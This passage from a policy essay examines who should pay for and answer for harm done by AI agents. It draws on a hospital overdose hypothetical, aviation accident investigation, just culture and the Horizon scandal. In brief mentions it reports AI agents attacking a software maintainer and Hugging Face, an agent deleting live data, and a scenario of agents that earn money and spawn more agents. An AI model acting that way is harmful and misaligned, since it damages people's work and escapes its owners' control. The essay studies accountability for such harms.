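| Less dangerous | "Pomeranian", such as a city's chatbot that gives businesses wrong legal advice. The owner corrects mistakes and compensates people. | "Fox", such as an open-source model that thousands of developers have copied and changed. The law mostly tolerates it. |
| More dangerous | "Pit bull", such as a system that ranks emergency patients. The law regulates it closely and holds the owner liable. | "Wolf", such as a network of agents that earn money and create more agents. Existing law may reach nobody. |

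Seán Boddy and colleagues' *Charter of the AI Forest* proposes rules for AI agents modelled on medieval English law, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026). Medieval law treated dogs, foxes and wolves differently. The Charter of the Forest of 1217, for example, fined owners in the royal forests three shillings if they had not clipped their dogs' claws to stop them chasing deer. Under the proposal, an agent with an owner would carry a "digital collar" that identified the owner and described what the agent could do. An agent without an owner could become a kind of corporation, but would need assets or insurance before it could use the open network. Weinstock suggests in the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026) that a bank's website could turn away any agent without a collar.

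A collar would have been most useful to Shambaugh. Weinstock's example of a fox with no owner seems to be Shambaugh's case, but the Matplotlib agent had an anonymous owner. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, Farrar's example of one version of the wolf scenario, belonged to OpenAI. Ownerless agents may appear, but these incidents were failures to identify or control an agent that somebody owned.

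The comparison with dogs is of little help to the hospital's patient, who already knows where the agent came from. A dog usually has one keeper, but this agent has a developer that can change its behaviour, a hospital that decides how to use it, and perhaps a third company that supplies the underlying model. If the agent were labelled with the hospital's name, she would know whom to sue first, but not how the three should share the cost of compensating her.

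### Whoever can best prevent or insure the harm

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose the developer could make its software block any order above twice the usual dose. This would cost $200,000 once, or $500 for each of its 400 hospital customers, whereas slower approvals would cost each hospital $1 million a year. The developer should therefore pay for tenfold overdoses, but the hospital should pay for mistakes that only a careful reader of the patient's record would catch, because it controls how much time the reader has.

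Under this approach, the doctor should almost never be the one who pays. She cannot change the software or the quota, and a single damages award could ruin her.

When nobody can prevent a harm cheaply, it makes more sense to ask who can insure against it. An insurer spreads the loss over many customers and can charge careless ones more. It might offer the hospital a lower premium for giving doctors ten minutes on risky orders, and ask for the logs as proof. Someone outside the hospital could then question the manager before anyone was hurt.

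Insurers have reasons to be wary, however. They set prices from past claims, and an agent's behaviour may change with each update. One faulty update could also injure patients in 400 hospitals in the same week, so the claims would arrive together. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A hospital's general policy may therefore not cover harm caused by the agent.

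The problem is clearest when an agent has no owner. Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026), by Tyler Cowen and Sonia Farrell Pearson, takes up the historian Yuval Noah Harari's question of what anyone could do to an entity with no money to lose and no body to imprison. Requiring capital or insurance would give the agent something to lose, or at least provide money to compensate victims. The minimum would have to be high enough that an owner could not avoid liability by dividing one agent's work among a thousand poorly funded ones, as Zucca fears.

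### Payment without an explanation

Companies can pay for harm without any person having to account for it. AECL settled with the Therac-25's first victim before her lawyer could question its staff, and a court convicted Air France and Airbus without examining the conduct of individual managers. If the hospital's insurer pays the patient, the manager may never learn who she was.

Defenders of liability can reply that it creates pressure inside the company. A hospital that pays for 11 injuries a year will want to know why they keep happening, and its directors can demand answers that no patient could get. Lawsuits can also force witnesses to testify and companies to hand over documents, but most defendants can settle before a case gets that far. Legislators could make it harder to keep information secret through a settlement. Florida, for instance, forbids its courts to issue orders that conceal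 a public hazard and treats private agreements that do so as unenforceable. Even then, somebody has to ask for the information, and a patient who needs money for her care may reasonably settle instead.

### Contracts that pass the cost on

A developer can pay the patient and then recover the money from the hospital or clinic through an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover another's losses. A large hospital chain could refuse to give one, but a small clinic would probably have to accept the developer's standard terms and could end up paying for a fault in software it had no way to inspect.

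Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, defends a similar result. His "Downstream Principle" holds that whoever receives a service is responsible for choosing to accept it, since nobody can make promises on another's behalf. A language model returns a recommendation, the software around it decides whether to act, and the end user has final responsibility for using the whole chain. Burgess argues that terms and conditions transfer the duty of safe use to that user, so the provider is responsible only for serious bugs.

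The principle is reasonable for a customer who can inspect a service, refuse it and find another. It works badly in the hospital, where the doctor did not choose the agent and the patient accepted no terms. Frankfurt Kurnit points out that contracts between businesses "do not bind consumers or regulators", and that courts may look closely at a company's disclaimer if the company designed or controlled the agent in practice.

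This protects the patient, but not the small clinic. The EU directive lets a manufacturer agree not to recover its losses from a small software maker that supplies it, but has no similar provision for small deployers. Construction law offers a better precedent, since many American states refuse to enforce clauses that make a subcontractor pay for the main contractor's own negligence. Similar laws for AI could stop a developer from making a clinic pay for defects that only the developer could fix.

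### Misuse the developer could not prevent

Developers fear having to pay for whatever customers do with their products. Ferguson was sympathetic to this fear in 2024, when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He dissented, arguing that the provider of a tool with both lawful and unlawful uses is at fault only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the tool to break the law. The FTC cancelled its order against Rytr in December 2025. Similar worries arise when an outsider hijacks an agent, a problem McCullagh also examines.

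Most of the rules described here already allow for this. Under AB 316, defendants can still argue that a misuse was unforeseeable or that another person caused the harm, and under the EU directive, courts judge a product by its reasonably foreseeable use. The objection would apply to a rule that made developers pay for every harm, but few people propose such a rule.

Developers can also foresee more misuse than they may admit. The hospital never told the developer about its quota, but if the developer receives usage data from its software, it can see one doctor approving 300 orders a shift at two minutes each. The developer could then warn the hospital or limit the pace of approvals. The developer would have a much better excuse if the hospital had secretly written a program to click "approve".

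### Useful products that never arrive

Heavy liability might keep a good agent off the market. If a hospital's system of handwritten orders injured 30 patients a year and the agent that replaced it injures 11, patients are better off with the agent. But a developer that must pay for all 11 injuries, and receives nothing for the 19 the agent prevents, may decide not to sell it.

Stanciuc quotes a Green member of the European Parliament who answered this kind of argument by saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The remark is fair about products that are simply defective, but it does not address a product that hurts some people and saves more. The better reply is that a hospital gaining from those 19 prevented injuries should be willing to pay a price that covers compensation for the other 11. If it is not, the agent may be profitable only because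 injured patients are bearing part of its cost.

Prices don't always adjust this smoothly. In the 1980s several American companies stopped making the whooping cough vaccine as lawsuits mounted, although the vaccine saved far more children than it could have harmed. In 1986 Congress created a fund, paid for by a small tax on each dose, that compensates people for certain injuries without requiring them to prove fault. A similar fund for medical agents could pay patients quickly and keep developers in business. But patients could no longer sue, and a lawsuit is often their only way to make the manager explain the quota, so the law creating the fund would have to give someone else the power to demand that explanation.

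## Investigations that separate learning from punishment

In aviation, investigators can demand an explanation but cannot fine, sue or dismiss anyone. Courts and employers can still do those things in separate proceedings. The reasoning is that people will probably explain their mistakes more fully to someone who can't punish them, and a full explanation may save future passengers' lives.

### How aviation keeps the two apart

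The rules come from Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation. They make preventing accidents the sole objective of an investigation and rule out apportioning blame or liability. The law journal article *Accident Investigators Are the Guardians of Public Safety* calls this principle the investigators' "mantra". Each country must have an investigation authority that is independent of its aviation regulator, because the regulator's own decisions may have contributed to an accident. Investigators have unrestricted access to the wreckage and the recordings.

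Under the rules, a country may not release witness statements, cockpit voice recordings or investigators' opinions for purposes other than the investigation, such as a trial, unless a designated authority decides that the benefits of disclosure outweigh the likely damage to this and future investigations. Investigators may not publish the names of the people involved.

This protection has gaps. A controller giving a statement cannot know how a judge will strike that balance years later. The final report is public, and countries differ on whether courts may use it. American courts may not use the NTSB's conclusions about probable cause in lawsuits for damages, but in 2014 the English Court of Appeal let a judge consider an official accident report in a negligence claim against a pilot.

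Prosecutors can also build their own cases. In October 2001 two aircraft collided on a runway at Linate airport in Milan, killing 118 people, and an Italian court later gave a controller and three administrators long prison sentences. The court did look beyond the operator, but FlightGlobal thought the severity of the sentences "smacked of scapegoating" and would teach aviation staff to avoid drawing attention to themselves. It pointed to the Netherlands, where controllers reported fewer incidents after the authorities prosecuted three of them over a near-collision at Schiphol in 1998. Moxon reported that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, said such prosecutions create a "don't get caught" culture.

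The investigators are also less separate from companies than from courts. The airline and the manufacturer can propose advisers who take part in the investigation, because these companies know the aircraft best. A country whose citizens died can send an expert, who may visit the site and receive the final report but can see only the facts that investigators have approved for release.

### Denmark's change of law

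By 2000, Danish air traffic controllers were not reporting when aircraft came too close together, because they feared punishment. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) describes the law that parliament passed in 2001 to change this. Controllers, pilots and mechanics must report safety incidents, and can be fined if they don't. Anyone who reports within 72 hours is immune from prosecution and discipline over the incident, and anyone who reveals the reporter's identity commits an offence. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller must also report it to get immunity.

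The immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. An employer can still retrain a controller or take them off duty if they are no longer competent, but not as a punishment.

Denmark gave its early results in *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for a conference of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. Reports about flight operations rose by more than 75% compared with the old voluntary system. In 2002 the authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds, about 870 of them on air traffic control, including many of a type that nobody had reported before. From these, the authority and the air traffic service learned of numerous situations in which an aircraft could have strayed onto a runway in use, and acted on them.

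These figures come from the authority that ran the scheme, and they count reports, not accidents. Denmark introduced the duty to report, the confidentiality and the immunity at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from immunity alone. But the drop in Dutch reports after a prosecution suggests that fear of punishment matters.

The Danish immunity excludes accidents, so a similar rule at the hospital would not protect the doctor after the overdose, but it would have protected her a month earlier if she had reported nearly approving a tenfold dose. A few such reports might have exposed the quota before anyone was hurt. Denmark also passed a law on confidential, non-punitive reporting for its health service, which took effect in 2004.

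### Just culture and its tests

An organisation that promises not to punish honest mistakes has to decide which mistakes are honest. A just culture is a rule for treating honest mistakes, risky habits and recklessness differently after an accident.

The psychologist James Reason popularised the substitution test in the 1990s. Investigators imagine replacing the person involved with someone in the same job, with similar training and only the information available to that person at the time. If the replacement would probably have done the same, blaming the individual achieves little, because the next person in the job will make the same mistake. Investigators can also ask the person's colleagues whether they are sure they would have acted differently.

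David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, sorts conduct by the choice behind it:

- **Human error** is a slip that nobody chooses, such as reading 50 as 5. The employer should console the person and improve the process.
- **At-risk behaviour** is a choice whose danger the person has stopped noticing, or wrongly believes is justified. The employer should coach the person and remove whatever rewards the habit.
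- **Recklessness** is a conscious decision to ignore a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The employer should discipline the person.

Marx wants employers to disregard how much harm resulted, so a doctor who approves 300 orders without reading them should get the same response whether or not a patient is injured.

Hospitals mostly use these tests on clinical staff, but they can be applied to anyone who makes decisions. Suppose again that the manager dismissed two written complaints about the quota, and that a product lead at the developer decided to release software that accepts ten times the usual dose without a warning.

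| Person | Would a competent peer have done the same? | Marx's category |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Probably, unless any trained nurse would recognise 50 milligrams as dangerous | Human error |
| Doctor | Probably, with two minutes for each order | At-risk behaviour, if she had stopped reading the orders |
| Manager | Perhaps in setting the quota; probably not in dismissing both complaints | At-risk behaviour at first; recklessness if they understood the complaints and ignored them |
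| Product lead | Depends on what other developers do | At-risk behaviour; recklessness if tests had shown tenfold errors |

Coaching the doctor to read more carefully would be useless while the quota stayed in place. Marx advises removing whatever rewards the habit, so an inquiry that began with the doctor's conduct becomes one about the manager's.

Under Marx's categories, a manager who never opened the complaints is less culpable than one who read them, because only the second consciously ignored a risk. The substitution test works better here, because a competent manager would have opened the complaints and timed a few checks before setting any quota.

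The test is weaker for the product lead. If no competing product warns about extreme doses, a typical peer would have released the software too. Many managers at NASA could have passed the same test in 1986, after years of flying with damaged O-rings. In 1932, the owners of two tugboats without working radios argued in court that most tugs had none. Judge Learned Hand, who later proposed the formula for negligence, held that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. Investigators judging a designer should therefore ask both what peers usually do and what a competent peer could have done with the same time and budget.

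The safety researcher Sidney Dekker has a more basic objection to these schemes. Somebody has to decide whether conduct counts as at-risk or reckless, and Dekker thinks the important question is who has the power to decide.

The case of RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Tennessee, shows why. In December 2017 she overrode the controls on an automated drug cabinet and gave a patient a paralysing drug instead of a sedative. The patient died, and Vaught promptly admitted her mistake. State health officials reviewed the case in 2018 and took no action against her. After prosecutors charged her in 2019, the officials reopened their case. The nursing board revoked her licence in 2021, and a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide in 2022. She had missed several warnings, including one on the vial's cap. But she said nurses at the hospital routinely overrode the cabinet, and prosecutors did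 not charge the hospital.

Several bodies judged the same few minutes of work and reached different conclusions. An organisation still needs a line between acceptable and blameworthy conduct, or it would have to excuse a nurse who was drunk, and not every such line is arbitrary. But because judgments can differ, nobody with a stake in the result should draw the line. If the hospital's manager, or someone who reports to the manager, decides whether the doctor was reckless, the quota may never come up.

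### Horizon

The British Post Office had a large stake in the result when it investigated the people who ran its branches. These subpostmasters were mostly self-employed, and from 1999 they kept their accounts on Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded that they repay the money. It used its own investigators to question them and its own lawyers to bring most of the prosecutions.

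Much of the missing money had existed only in the software. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), there were reportedly more than 900 convictions based on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 convictions in the previous 11 years. The Court of Appeal overturned some of them, and in May 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more in a single Act.

A rule of evidence made these convictions easier. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that English law once required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the requirement, and since 2000 courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If a defendant shows that the computer may have been faulty, the prosecution must prove that it was working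 properly.

In practice, a subpostmaster could see that a total was wrong but not why. The Post Office and Fujitsu held the error records that might have raised a doubt. The defendants had to prove a fault without the evidence they needed, as Thiokol's engineers had to on the night before Challenger's launch.

In July 2025, a public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its final report. It concluded that the Post Office's leaders should have realised the Horizon IT system was unreliable, yet kept up "the fiction that its data was always accurate" when they prosecuted subpostmasters (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). It also found a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves as a result of their ordeal. Williams called the ordeal "disastrous", both for people held liable for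 small sums and for those wrongly imprisoned (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025, *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read*).

That volume dealt with the harm and the compensation. The other five cover how the harm happened and whom Williams criticises. In July, Williams (2026) wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that they were still some months away, partly because he must first let the people he criticises respond. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* reports that the police are waiting for the final report before they recommend any charges. Here punishment has to wait for learning, and both come late. The Post Office began prosecuting subpostmasters over Horizon within a few years of its introduction, but more than two decades later the police have yet to recommend charges against any of its executives.

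Courts in England and Wales still presume that computers work. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed abolishing the presumption, but withdrew her amendment after the minister offered to change court rules instead. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Lord Arbuthnot's reply that France, Germany and India are stricter about computer evidence and their criminal courts have not "ground to a halt". In the same debate, Lord Beamish complained that the Post Office was opposing the first appeal over Capture, the faulty system some branches had used before Horizon.

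The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) show that it approved draft changes to the hearsay rules for consultation, but worried about "potentially severe consequences" if prosecutors had to prove in every case that a computer had worked. The next amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, took effect on 5 October and did not change the hearsay rules.

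The committee's worry is reasonable, since almost any modern prosecution involves a text message or a phone record. The Ministry of Justice suggested limiting the problem by changing the rule only for evidence that software, including AI, generates, and not for messages or photographs that a device merely stores. The government has also argued, according to DIGIT, that the Post Office cases went wrong because of deliberate failures to disclose evidence, which a different presumption would not have prevented. But a prosecutor who must prove that a system works has to produce its error records or risk losing the case, while the present rule gives prosecutors an incentive not to look for them.

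The ministry's examples of software evidence include an automated report based on what hospital staff enter into handheld devices. If the hospital accused its doctor of a crime and offered the approval log as evidence, an English court would start by presuming that the log was right.

### Who investigates AI agents

The companies involved still conduct most investigations of AI agents. Software firms commonly write a "blameless post-mortem", a review of a failure that describes what people did and knew without punishing them for it. Engineers at Google and Etsy helped popularise the practice, and Etsy's engineers drew openly on just culture. The customer's founder and the hosting company gave the public accounts of the PocketOS deletion. Each had a reason to emphasise the other's mistakes, but the accounts still did some good, and the hosting company fixed its deletion delay within days.

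Incident databases collect such accounts so that others can learn from them. The AI Incident Database relies mainly on news articles and public submissions, and its editors cannot make anyone hand over logs, so its entry on the Matplotlib attack did not name the agent's owner. Nor can the editors learn of a harm that everyone involved keeps quiet. A database like this can still show that agents have deleted live data before, which makes it harder for the next company to call a deletion unforeseeable.

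Newer laws require some companies to report incidents. Under the EU's AI Act as adopted in 2024, the developer of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to a national authority within 15 days of learning of it, or 10 days if someone has died. The limit is two days for widespread harm or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The developer must then investigate, and must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect the search for causes. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the developer. Medsker and Virmani (2026) complain in *The accountability vacuum* that the EU has since pushed meaningful enforcement of the Act back to 2027–2028.

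California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour limit. Both laws are mainly about catastrophes, such as a developer losing control of a model.

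| Route | Who writes the account | Who receives it | Would it cover the overdose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company post-mortem | The hospital or the developer | Usually only colleagues | If the company chooses |
| AI Incident Database | Journalists, volunteers and editors | The public | If somebody makes it public |
| EU AI Act | The developer | A national authority | Mostly through the separate rules for medical devices, if the agent counts as one |
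| California's SB 53 | The developer of a very powerful model | A state office | Almost certainly not |

The PocketOS deletion and the Matplotlib attack would probably not qualify under either the EU's rules for high-risk systems or California's law. Both laws also protect whistleblowers, but whistleblowers usually report what someone else has done. Neither law gives Danish-style immunity to an engineer or a doctor who reports their own mistake.

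Many cases lack an independent investigator with the power to demand evidence. The NTSB could examine Uber's managers as well as its driver because the AI system was in a car. No government body held an inquiry into the Therac-25. In 2023, England created an independent investigator for health care, with legal protection for what staff tell it, so an English version of the hospital case might get a proper investigation. But it investigates only a small number of subjects, and in 2025 a government-commissioned review recommended moving it into the health care regulator. That move might make doctors less willing to talk to it.

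### Can a blameless review hold anyone answerable?

Suppose the hospital holds a blameless review. The manager says the quota was too high, everyone agrees to lower it, and nobody tells the patient. She could fairly say that "blameless" means nobody has to answer to her, and that people with power are using a kind word to excuse themselves.

A review can also avoid blame by being vague. Medsker and Virmani warn that "autonomous behavior" can serve as a final explanation that identifies no one responsible. A post-mortem has this fault if it concludes that "the agent behaved unexpectedly", or if it blames "the process" without establishing who designed it. Thompson made the same complaint about the September 11 commission.

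Dekker replies that giving an account is a form of accountability. Requiring someone to tell the people affected what they did and why they thought it was right is not lenient. Many injured patients want an explanation and a promise of change at least as much as punishment. A manager who expects to lose their job will consult a lawyer and say very little, so the threat of punishment can prevent the patient from getting an explanation.

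This is a good reply, but it applies only to reviews that reach the right people. The manager owes the explanation to the injured patient as well as to colleagues. The hospital would have to give her the findings, let her ask questions, and have someone from outside check the manager's account against the records. The findings can identify posts without naming people. From "The manager responsible for the rota received two complaints and did not reply", the patient learns who had the power to prevent the injury, and the hospital learns which job needs to change.

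The promise should also cover only people who give a full and honest account. Denmark protects people who report and fines those who don't, and a hospital could similarly protect a manager who discloses the complaints but not one who hides them. A court or a professional body would still deal with recklessness.

That court would have to find its own evidence, and the separation can then work against the operator. Aviation's rules protect statements to investigators, but a court can still seek original records from whoever made them. The hospital's original records include a log of every order the doctor approved. The manager's failure to ask how long a check takes left no record, and might come out only in a protected interview. Unless the hospital has also kept the complaints and a record of every change to the quota, a prosecutor who cannot use the interviews will be able to build a case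 against the doctor but not the manager.
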